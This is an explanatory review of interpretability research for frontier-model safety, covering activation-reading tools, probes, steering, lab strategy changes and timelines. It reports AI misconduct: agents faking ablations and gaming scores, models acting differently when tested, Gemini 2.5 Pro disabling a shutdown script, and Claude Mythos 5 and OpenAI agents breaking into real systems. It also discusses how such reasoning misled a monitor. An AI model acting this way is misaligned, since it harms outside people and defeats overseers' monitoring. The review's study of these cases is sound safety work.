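Agents might do better with tools that translate a model's activations into words. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three such tools in *Would this change your answer?*, using ordinary behaviour that nobody had planted. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B answered that a function called `randomNum(max, min)` returns numbers from 2 to 9 when called as `randomNum(10, 2)`, but it returns 2 to 11. The parameter names caused the mistake. The model made it in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

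An agent saw the conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. It could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The first was a set of labelled SAE features. The other two were trained models: an *activation oracle*, which answers questions about activations, and a *natural-language autoencoder*, which describes an activation in free text.

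None of the tools made the agent's predictions more accurate. This held for two target models and for agents built on models from three companies. Karvonen and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, without success. The tools' outputs usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases.

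Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had explained a puzzling behaviour. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. Claude Opus could guess the cause in all four cases from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the common defence that such tools suggest hypotheses people wouldn't think of.

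These results concern explanations of *behaviour*, and the agents could only read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded patching because it would come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. The study therefore isn't evidence against agents that explain circuits by intervening on them, as HYVE does.

Activation-reading tools have looked better in tests where researchers plant a hidden behaviour and ask an agent to find it, though even there the benefit varies. *AuditBench* (2026) reports that tools using the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in models trained one way, but left it roughly flat in models trained another way. The best tools for testing the model from outside did better in every case. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), which planted biases in medical models, all three internal methods helped agents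 find racial bias, but one made agents worse at finding age bias. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow training often leaves traces that have nothing to do with the prompt, and an agent can look for whatever seems out of place.

### Good at fixing, less good at judging

Agents do much better at research when they have a score to improve. Chen and colleagues had agents try to fix ten well-known faults in small open models, including deception and giving in to a user's mistaken opinion. The agents proposed training methods, tested them and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours. For every fault, the model trained with their best method also did better than the model without that training on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

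The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced researchers on all seven faults for which people had submitted ideas. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents. Each person proposed an idea without seeing how it performed, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. However, the main reason to use agents is that they can make so many attempts cheaply.

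Interpretability has few scores this hard to dispute. Someone has to decide which questions matter and which explanations are good enough, and current models are poor judges of research. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tested whether models could pick the better of two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' preference in 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

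With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about plus or minus 10 percentage points. The human judgements used as the standard are also unreliable. Agreement between researchers was only about 53% before they discussed the proposals, and Baig and colleagues raised it to 77% by keeping only confident judgements and pairs with a clear gap in score. Agents may be bad at comparing proposals partly because experts haven't agreed on what good safety research looks like.

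### Who checks the explanations?

The simplest danger is that an agent reports work it didn't do. A talk called *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes agents that claimed to have run ablations when their code showed they hadn't. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Software can catch much of this by reading the code and rerunning it. Chen and colleagues also made agents write up each method before seeing its result, so that the agents couldn't invent a justification afterwards.

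Honest work can also produce false explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard methods, including causal ones, can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent signs of social emotion. They had run many statistical tests without correcting for the false positives expected by chance.

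Automation makes this problem bigger because agents run so many tests. If a false explanation passed a test 5% of the time and an agent got three tries per neuron, an agent that proposed only false explanations would still find one that passed for about 14% of neurons. In Llama-3.1-8B, that would be about 65,000 false labels. Running the same agents on a random network would show how often this happens.

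Errors that the checker shares with the model under study are harder to find. According to MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026), Fornasiere and colleagues gave one copy of a model a fixation on Italian food and another a fixation on military submarines, and built an activation oracle from each. Each oracle was good at spotting the other model's fixation but tended to miss its own. If a developer used a deceptive model to interpret itself, it could miss its own deception in the same way, even if it wasn't trying to hide it.

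Using a different company's model as the checker should help, but the two models may not be fully independent. GPT-5, which judged the explanations in the study by Haklay and colleagues, also showed signs of having memorized the famous circuit. The interpreting models in the studies above were mostly far more capable than the models they explained. But a safety team studying the world's most capable model would have to use a weaker model, a rival model of similar capability or the model itself as the checker.

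Benchmarks with known answers can measure how often an agent is right under particular conditions, and they expose agents that guess or skip experiments. But an agent that does well on them may not do equally well on a frontier system. The known circuits are small, and Gemini's results on Llama show that a good score can fail to transfer. Researchers could also plant a flaw in a large model and count how often agents find it, but if planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, that count would overstate the agents' reliability.

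Causal tests can check an explanation without anyone having to trust the agent that proposed it. The agent can predict what the model will do on new prompts or after a certain change to its activations, and separate software can choose the cases and run them. The agent must not choose the cases itself, because it could avoid those on which its explanation fails. If the predictions hold, the explanation is useful at least for cases like those tested.

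Such tests work best for positive claims, such as "this head copies the recipient's name". If an agent reports that it found no mechanism for deception, no single experiment can test that claim, because it depends on everything the agent didn't examine. The post *Prospects for Alignment Automation* predicts rapid progress from automated interpretability because software can check many of its results. It also warns that simple automation may help only with safety problems that have precise objectives, and the search for deception doesn't have one yet.

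## What interpretability now does for the safety of frontier models

Safety teams already work with the internals of the most capable models, and very little of that work requires the kind of explanation researchers have for how toy networks do modular addition. A team can detect a concept, weaken it or read it out without knowing how the model computes it. The main tools are probes, steering and a newer method called the Jacobian lens.

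### Detecting, changing and reading concepts

A probe is the simplest of them. Researchers collect activations $h$ from examples with and without some property, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. They then fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

is close to 1 when the property is present and close to 0 when it is absent. The model has already computed $h$, so the probe costs almost nothing to run. In Llama-3.1-8B, it would add 4,096 multiplications per token to the roughly 8 billion that the model does anyway.

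That makes probes a natural first layer of monitoring, with a slower, more careful monitor checking only what they flag. Google DeepMind recommends them for this, citing a result by Cunningham and colleagues that monitors built on a model's activations work well for detecting misuse of frontier models. Anthropic also layered its checks when it searched for security incidents in 2026, though its first layer was a text scan, not a probe. The scan narrowed 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million, which a Claude model then reviewed.

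Probes for misuse are easier to train than probes for deception, because developers can collect thousands of examples of misuse. Nobody has a comparable set of examples of a frontier model actually deceiving its developers. Researchers can train a probe on staged lies, but it may learn to detect only the staging. Google DeepMind regards existing work on deception probes as a proof of concept and sees significant conceptual problems with the obvious approaches.

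*Steering* means adding a direction to the activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. Its best-known use on a frontier model concerned Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on that model, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at noticing when it was in a test, and it behaved accordingly. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the activations on a prompt about being tested with those on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference:

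$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}})$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. With the model's awareness of the test partly suppressed, misaligned behaviour reappeared at a rate of roughly 8%, according to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The direction came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better.

The true rate outside tests may differ from 8%, because the subtraction removed only part of the awareness and pushing activations to unusual values can change behaviour for unrelated reasons. Google DeepMind calls it a core difficulty to verify that an effect comes from suppressing awareness of the test. One check is to subtract random vectors of the same length and see whether misbehaviour rises as much. Still, Anthropic used a very simple intervention to make a test informative again after it had stopped measuring anything.

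Probes and steering both require someone to choose the concept first. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, instead lists the words that an activation in the middle of the model points towards, including words that the model never writes. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which records how much each number in a later vector changes when someone nudges each number in an earlier one. The slopes differ from token to token, so the lens averages them over many positions in a body of text. This gives one matrix $J_\ell$ for each layer. In outline, the readout is

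$$\text{word scores} = W_U\,J_\ell\,h_\ell$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for the next token. On the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a lens that works should show "Texas" at some middle layer, even though the model writes only "Austin".

Anthropic reports using methods of this kind to find a "mental workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts absent from its output. The readouts aren't fully reliable, partly because of the averaging. For example, if a slope is 2 at three positions and a noisy −14 at a fourth, the average is −2, which has the wrong sign. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, an improved version by Kola Ayonrinde and Jack Lindsey. It sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readouts. In their tests, it showed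 the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

All of this only labels parts. A lens that shows "Texas" doesn't explain how the model got there from Dallas.

### Did Claude believe it was in a simulation?

The incidents behind Anthropic's search were a very public test of internal evidence. Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 had no internet access according to its prompt, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Its task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional company. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. It then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a real security company's database.

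The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. That would mean the model was confused. But if it had doubts and set them aside, it was willing to risk attacking real people's systems to finish a task, which calls for a different response.

Most of the evidence that changed Anthropic's mind came from rerunning the model, not from looking inside it. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly done so only 1% of the time. Researchers also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI plan, making its surroundings look more real. The share of reruns in which it wrote that the target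 might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It abandoned the upload by its original route only when a line of output was an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, and in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Anthropic then looked for doubts that the model had not written down. The *template lens*, or T-lens, scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored higher than usual at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. Descriptions from a natural-language autoencoder also suggested doubt. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the model explicitly called its environment simulated, the description indicated that the environment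 was real, although nothing in the surrounding text did.

These signals are small, and the second is hard to interpret without knowing how often the tool outputs "real" when a model is actually in a simulation. In one description, the model had confirmed that a "real" Stripe checkout page had loaded. The word "real" there might reflect a hidden belief about the internet, or only that the page looked like Stripe's.

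The descriptions also suggested that the model was rationalising in 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (4%). But Anthropic notes that the model was writing an argument for continuing, so a description of it as building a justification may simply summarise the text. With a second model, Anthropic found the signal in 10 of 210 answers in which the model carried on despite having said that it would not attack real targets, and found no reliable signal in answers in which it chose to stop. At a rate of about 5%, though, it would not be surprising to find none in a comparison of fewer than about 60 answers.

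Anthropic gave this evidence little weight, calling the results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive". It said it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is sensible for today's tools but uncomfortable, because the written reasoning had misled Anthropic in July. In Anthropic's test on the transcript, an automated monitor that reads such reasoning also missed the incident, because the model's arguments led it to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

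Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues studied the incident through the model's behaviour and stated reasoning in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), so their main conclusion didn't depend on internal evidence. They found that the model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They saw similar problems in models from other companies.

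Some people outside the field want more than interpretability can now provide. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, returned to its earlier question about "non-transcript evidence", meaning evidence beyond what the model wrote. The office had asked Anthropic to rule out that the model had reached a correct conclusion and then reasoned its way out of it. Interpretability tools can't rule that out and, if anything, weakly suggest that it did.

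Internal evidence doesn't seem to have affected Anthropic's overall assessment of risk either. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how the report raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" and raised the rating because of uncertainty, not new evidence of any kind.

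### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had given up on complete reverse engineering. It now chooses problems that matter for making advanced AI safe and uses whatever methods work on them, an approach it calls *pragmatic interpretability*.

One reason was disappointment with its own and other people's ambitious work. Superposition, backup mechanisms and the errors in learned dictionaries remained problems. Models had meanwhile begun to reason at length and use tools, which most methods were not designed for. A model that writes out its reasoning picks each token partly at random, and every token affects what follows. If researchers edit one sentence of the reasoning, the rest may turn out completely different, so they can't easily isolate that sentence's effect.

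The other reason was that researchers can now study behaviour that was hypothetical a few years ago. Models recognise tests, exploit flaws in how they are scored and sometimes resist shutdown. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change, Nanda (2025) used work on Sonnet 4.5 as his first example. He said that ambitious reverse engineering had contributed nothing to that result, and that subtracting one difference between two prompts had worked.

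The team now measures progress with *proxy tasks*, which researchers can attempt today and which track a goal they can't yet test directly. If the goal is to stop future models from acting differently in tests, one proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model. The team learned the value of this from its work on SAEs. For the first half of 2024, it tried to reduce reconstruction error without knowing how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful. It learned much more once it tried to use SAEs.

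Researchers are supposed to try the simplest methods first, and sometimes these don't involve the model's internals at all. The team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. Methods that use internals took a lot of resources to apply to such a large model, so the researchers began by reading its written reasoning. The model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Changing the prompt was a causal test similar to patching, but it took far fewer resources.

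This strategy places less weight on toy models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* does not count them, or small language models such as GPT-2 small, among the settings likely to be useful whatever the exact goal. These models differ so much from frontier models that researchers may end up studying quirks that don't generalise. The team will still support such projects, but it wants a more convincing argument for them. The work on months and weekdays gives this caution some support, since Llama had the same Fourier features as the toy networks but used a different algorithm for the task.

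The team thinks interpretability is good at producing insights but weak at being complete or precise. It has therefore also changed its goal from proving that a model is aligned to gathering enough evidence to decide whether one suspicious action was malicious or a mistake. The Mythos 5 investigation was an attempt to answer this kind of question.

### Anthropic's change a year later

Anthropic's interpretability team had worked for years towards decomposing models into interpretable parts and explaining how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now focuses more on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science, such as studying how models think and how training generalises, but no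 longer only at the level of individual mechanisms.

Google DeepMind stressed disappointing results, but Lindsey emphasizes that Anthropic needs interpretability to explain misbehaviour that has already happened, catch it in training and deployment, and predict how future training will affect its models. After incidents such as the PyPI attack, people ask what the model was "thinking" and what led it to act. Lindsey considers these natural questions for interpretability, and his team has put significant effort into investigating such incidents.

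The announcement also gives a reason that has become more pressing since 2025. Developers currently monitor models largely by reading their outputs and written reasoning. Lindsey expects this to work less well as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Google DeepMind thinks the field will probably move to models that reason in vectors instead of words, which would leave no written reasoning to read.

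This is a good argument for working on internal monitors, but it doesn't show that they will be ready. In its September assessment, Anthropic trusted written reasoning more than internal evidence, and Karvonen and colleagues found that free-text descriptions of activations didn't help an agent predict what would change a model's behaviour. Researchers also check tools like these partly against what the model writes. If written reasoning becomes less informative, researchers will need internal tools more but have fewer ways to check them, so it is important to calibrate the tools while the text is still fairly informative.

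### The case for ambitious work

Leo Gao, one of the researchers who trained OpenAI's weight-sparse models, still defends the goal of full understanding, though he speaks for himself and not for OpenAI's team. He argues that a partial tool, one that works without an explanation, relies on some regularity in the models it was tested on. If a later model lacks that regularity, the tool may stop working without its users noticing. For example, subtracting one direction might do little to a model that represents "this is a test" in several separate ways. Someone who understood how the model recognises tests could predict this failure.

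Gao compares the aim with debugging a program. When two explanations predict the same behaviour, a programmer can look at what the program computes to see which is right. Safety teams face the same problem with any model that might be behaving well only because it predicts that it is being monitored. The evidence that this approach works is modest and comes from small models. For example, researchers used the bracket circuit in a sparse model to predict that the model would fail on long lists, which no probe or steering vector would have led them to predict.

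Defenders of ambitious work also say that basic understanding often becomes useful late and in ways nobody expected. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around its applications, let alone applications within ten years. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

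Another worry is that the pragmatic standard selects the wrong research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out that interpretability methods have extra overhead but compete with simpler methods that don't. The projects that survive are the ones that beat a benchmark, whether or not they taught anyone how a model works. The paper also argues that natural-language autoencoders fail by both standards, because researchers can't trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the description may include thoughts the model didn't have.

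Google DeepMind's team agrees that the most valuable discoveries may come from undirected research, and that some of the field should pursue it. But it thinks curiosity-driven projects are already over-represented because researchers enjoy them, so an additional researcher would do more good on a practical problem. The team also says it would welcome a complicated method that verifiably works on an important task, including one from ambitious reverse engineering or singular learning theory. The dispute is therefore largely about how to divide people and money, though there is a harder disagreement over whether partial understanding can ever be enough to trust a very capable model.

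### Can interpretability rule out deception?

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as optimistic that it can help demonstrate misalignment, but also as saying that "failure to do so tells us little". Nanda doesn't think interpretability or any other current line of research will produce highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence. He would use interpretability as one safeguard among several, and thinks that helping with earlier systems is enough to justify the investment.

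An invented example illustrates the asymmetry. Suppose one model in ten is deceptive, and a tool flags 60% of deceptive models and 1% of honest ones. If the tool flags a model, the probability that the model is deceptive rises from 10% to 87%. If it doesn't, the probability falls only to about 4%. The tool would have to catch 99.9% of deceptive models to bring that probability down to 1 in 9,000. Showing this by testing alone would require running the tool on about 3,000 deceptive models and catching every one, and those models would have to resemble the one the developer is worried about.

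Nanda's argument is persuasive about today's tools but weaker against Gao's goal. A researcher with a complete explanation of a model wouldn't need thousands of deceptive examples, because the explanation would show whether the model had a mechanism for deception. Nanda would reply that there is no prospect of such an explanation, and nothing published on large models contradicts him.

Using several safeguards helps less when they miss the same attacks. When a monitor that reads activations and one that reads written reasoning each miss 40% of attacks, the two together miss 16% if their errors are independent, but still 40% if the same attacks fool both. Google DeepMind values internal tools partly because it expects their errors to differ from those of other methods. The Mythos 5 incident gives some reason for hope, since the internal evidence hinted at doubts even though the written reasoning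 had persuaded a monitor. But an internal monitor would find no such doubts in a model that had convinced itself.

### What evidence would decide between them

A company could test Gao's worry directly by settling on its probes and steering recipes for one model, then applying them to the next few generations without looking at the results in between. Needing to refit a probe on new examples wouldn't count against partial tools, since refitting is easy, but failures that their users couldn't detect would. Google DeepMind's approach would look much safer if the tools kept working, or failed only in ways that routine checks revealed.

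Monitors need a second kind of test, because most published successes involve cases researchers already knew about. A developer could record an internal monitor's output during ordinary use and later compare it with misbehaviour found by other methods. If the monitor had raised a warning before anything suspicious appeared in the text, with few enough false alarms for people to investigate, internal evidence would deserve more weight than Anthropic gave it in September.

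Researchers who seek a full mechanistic account of a model could make their case by solving a safety problem that simpler methods can't. A suitable problem is to tell apart the two models Marks described, an honest one and a flatterer, whose answers match on every question people can check. Researchers could train such pairs and keep secret which model is which. A mechanistic account would meet Google DeepMind's standard if it identified the flatterer when probes, steering and questioning did not. If probes did just as well, that would weaken one of the best reasons for seeking a full account.

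A few more years without such a result wouldn't refute Gao, because he expects the benefits to come late. That makes the ambitious position hard to test unless its supporters set intermediate goals. They could try to repeat the bracket prediction in a large model, using an account of one of its mechanisms to predict a failure nobody has seen and then finding it. They could also try to show that each new ability takes less work to explain than the last. If explaining the hundredth circuit takes as long as the first, understanding won't accumulate in the way his argument requires.

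## How soon the gap could close

A date for closing the gap means little without a grade of understanding attached. Each grade needs its own finish line:

- *Labelling parts.* Nearly every part of a frontier model has a description that predicts when the part will be active, even weakly, and what it adds to the output.
- *Explaining one output.* Researchers can take any response, including the last step of a task that took an agent hours, and find out what caused it.
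- *Explaining one ability.* Researchers can state how the model writes code, for example, and correctly predict when the code will be insecure, even for kinds of prompt that nobody has tried.
- *Accounting for the whole model.* A searchable catalogue covers all the model's mechanisms, and people have good reason to believe that nothing important is missing.

### From image networks to production models

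Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, dates the field's early period to 2014–2020, when researchers found neurons for cars and wheels in image networks. They also traced a few connections, such as a car detector that checks for wheels below the car. Later steps reached different grades:

| Year | Result | Grade reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | Induction heads in two-layer language models, then in larger ones | One ability, in the small models |
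| 2023 | Modular addition in a one-layer transformer | One ability on all inputs, and nearly the whole model |
| 2023 | How Chinchilla picks the letter of an answer | Part of one ability |
| 2024 | Feature dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 | Labels |
| 2025 | Attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku | Single outputs, for about a quarter of prompts |
| 2026 | Calendar questions in Llama-3.1-8B | Most of one ability |
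| 2026 | Neuron descriptions for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Labels, tested on new text |

Anthropic scaled labelling from a one-layer model in 2023 to a production model in 2024. Explaining abilities has scaled much more slowly. It took three years to get from modular addition to a comparably careful account of how a model with 8 billion parameters answers calendar questions, and that account still doesn't explain how the model turns 14 into February.

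Researchers have made little progress on explaining whole models. The best explanations are still of toy networks, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) considers a 10-parameter network fully understood, but not a 432-parameter one. Progress on labels is therefore a poor guide to when anyone will fully explain a frontier model.

### Targets and what became of them

The best-known target comes from the same essay, which Amodei published in April 2025. He wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, but he gave no probability of success. Because the goal is to detect problems, very good labels and probes might meet it without anyone explaining how the model works.

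In a separate forecast, he said he would "bet strongly" that, on the trajectory of the time, interpretability would become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI". He expected this within 5–10 years, which means between 2030 and 2035.

The 2027 target has either a few weeks or about a year left, depending on whether "by 2027" includes the year itself. Anthropic has not reported a tool that meets it. When the company investigated the Mythos 5 incident in September 2026, it gave its internal evidence little weight. That same month, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard". He thought auditors would need new techniques to keep up, such as ones based on interpretability (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Behind the Curtain*). He is unlikely to have written this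 if Anthropic already had a tool that caught most problems.

It would also be hard to know when the company had reached the target, because nobody knows how many problems a model has, or therefore whether a tool has found most of them.

Anthropic set a more modest goal in February 2026 in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated safety goals. It aimed to use interpretability in its alignment assessments by 1 October 2026 in a way that produced "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The company had high confidence in the other parts of the goal but only moderate confidence in this part, partly because applying the techniques to a new frontier model might take longer than releasing it. The text is now in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of goals that the company has completed or changed.

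On 19 October, Anthropic retired the whole goal while it considered which goals work best for alignment. It reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all its recent system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) included interpretability evidence. It did not report whether that evidence had added anything to the behavioural tests, so outsiders can't tell whether the goal was met in substance.

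By contrast, Anthropic met another goal on the same list almost three months early. It wanted an automated system that could match human bounty hunters at getting past its safeguards against biological weapons. Across eight questions and three generations of safeguards, the system matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 cases. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounty programmes had taken weeks to months. Success in that project was easy to count, but nobody has yet found an equally simple way to measure "meaningful signal".

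Anthropic (2026) now has no dated goal for alignment or interpretability in its roadmap, although it plans to publish more of its thinking.

The boldest date comes from Eric Ho, chief executive of Goodfire, the startup where Cammarata works. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a July 2025 episode of Sequoia Capital's podcast, the hosts asked him when people would confidently understand a network's features, circuits and weights. He answered, "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out."

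Ho gave two reasons: Goodfire had already applied learned dictionaries to R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and automatic labelling gets better as the language models that write the labels improve. Both reasons support faster labelling much more than they support figuring out everything. He also expected that researchers might have to rethink the basic units of a network's computation, which is hard to schedule. His colleague Cammarata has since proposed going back to neurons as the basic units, but doesn't regard this as a full solution.

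Other researchers, including Neel Nanda and the returning head of ARC, are less optimistic. The head of ARC gives its most ambitious goals about a 10% chance of being achieved before broadly superhuman AI. Gao and colleagues hope to interpret a moderate-sized model completely, perhaps one as capable as GPT-3, but have set no date. These estimates cover different achievements, so averaging them would make no sense. The researchers roughly agree, though, that useful detection will come well before a complete account.

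### Forecasts for AI itself

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to predict when AI could replace human AI researchers. Its milestone is the *superhuman AI researcher*, reached when an AI company would rather have only AI systems doing its research than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected this milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

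Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast being unsurprising. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast, and then extrapolated in several ways:

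| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, fitted to the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line trend in the AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in how much staff think AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

Three of the four dates fall in 2027, but the methods aren't fully independent because they rely heavily on data from one company and on employees' estimates of their own productivity. Those estimates may be too optimistic. On the other hand, the simple trends leave out the further speed-up expected as AI takes over more of the research.

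The forecasts have also moved a lot. In the spring, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines. Even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. A model that was so far off within three months could be wrong again in either direction, though the dates moved earlier in each of these three updates.

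Anthropic's roadmap similarly describes it as plausible that its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams, including in AI, as soon as early 2027.

If these forecasts are right, AI capable of replacing researchers will arrive years before the deadline in Amodei's forecast for an "MRI for AI". Amodei foresaw this problem in 2025, when he wrote that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027 and described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. One of his remedies was to use export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. On his dates, that lead would be enough only if the interpretability advances arrived before the 2030 end of his range or powerful AI arrived after 2027.

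### Less time, but more labour

Short timelines give researchers less time before dangerous systems exist, but researchers may also soon have thousands of capable AI agents to help them. Whether this help makes up for the lost time depends on how much the agents speed up interpretability compared with AI development.

In an invented example, at today's pace, a complete account of a frontier model is 20 years away and dangerous AI is 4 years away. If agents made both kinds of research ten times as fast, the account would take 2 years and dangerous AI about 5 months. Dangerous AI would still come first, since an equal speedup doesn't change the order, but the wait between them would fall from 16 years to about 19 months. It is hard to imagine AI development pausing for 16 years, but a 19-month pause might be imaginable. Automation could therefore make a slowdown far more useful, even if it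 can't by itself deliver the account before dangerous AI arrives.

AI agents might help interpretability less than they help AI development, because agents do best when they have a score to improve. Developers can score a new training method by how well the resulting model predicts text, but there are few equally good scores for explanations. On the other hand, labelling and testing the parts of a network takes far less computing power than training a frontier model.

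The extra labour would also arrive late, because agents become most useful for interpretability at about the time people most need to check whether they can be trusted. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave people in an extremely bad position. If the agents that explain the next model are themselves misaligned, people can't rely on their explanations to decide whether it is safe.

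Investigators have already had to rely on AI agents they didn't trust. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside investigators had so much evidence to go through that they had to "heavily delegate" their analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents", VandeHei and Allen report. The investigation involved reading text that the OpenAI agents had written, which is much easier than tracing computations inside a model.

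### How many doublings?

Suppose that researchers understand 0.01% of a top model, the ceiling that Jacob Hilton gave in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. The number of times this share would have to double to reach 100% is

$$n = \log_2\frac{1}{0.0001} \approx 13.3$$

At one doubling a year, closing the gap takes about 13 years, until early 2040. At one doubling every three months, it takes 3.3 years, until spring 2030. So even from a tiny starting share, the work could succeed within a few years if progress is exponential and fast enough. But no one has measured the doubling time, and both rates are made up.

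The starting share is just as doubtful, because it depends on what people count. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. That would be about 3%. Other figures from the field give wildly different answers:

| What the share counts | Share | Time left at one doubling a year | Time left at one every three months |
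|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron poles with one main job, according to Cammarata | 90% | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| Prompts for which attribution graphs gave satisfying insight | 25% | 2 years | 6 months |
| Features found, out of a supposed billion | 3% | 5 years | 15 months |
| Inner workings of top models, according to Hilton | 0.01% | 13 years | 3.3 years |

The top row counts only labelled parts, so it doesn't mean that frontier models will be fully understood in two weeks. To calculate a meaningful percentage, researchers would have to know the total number of mechanisms, and finding that number would require much of the work of understanding the model.

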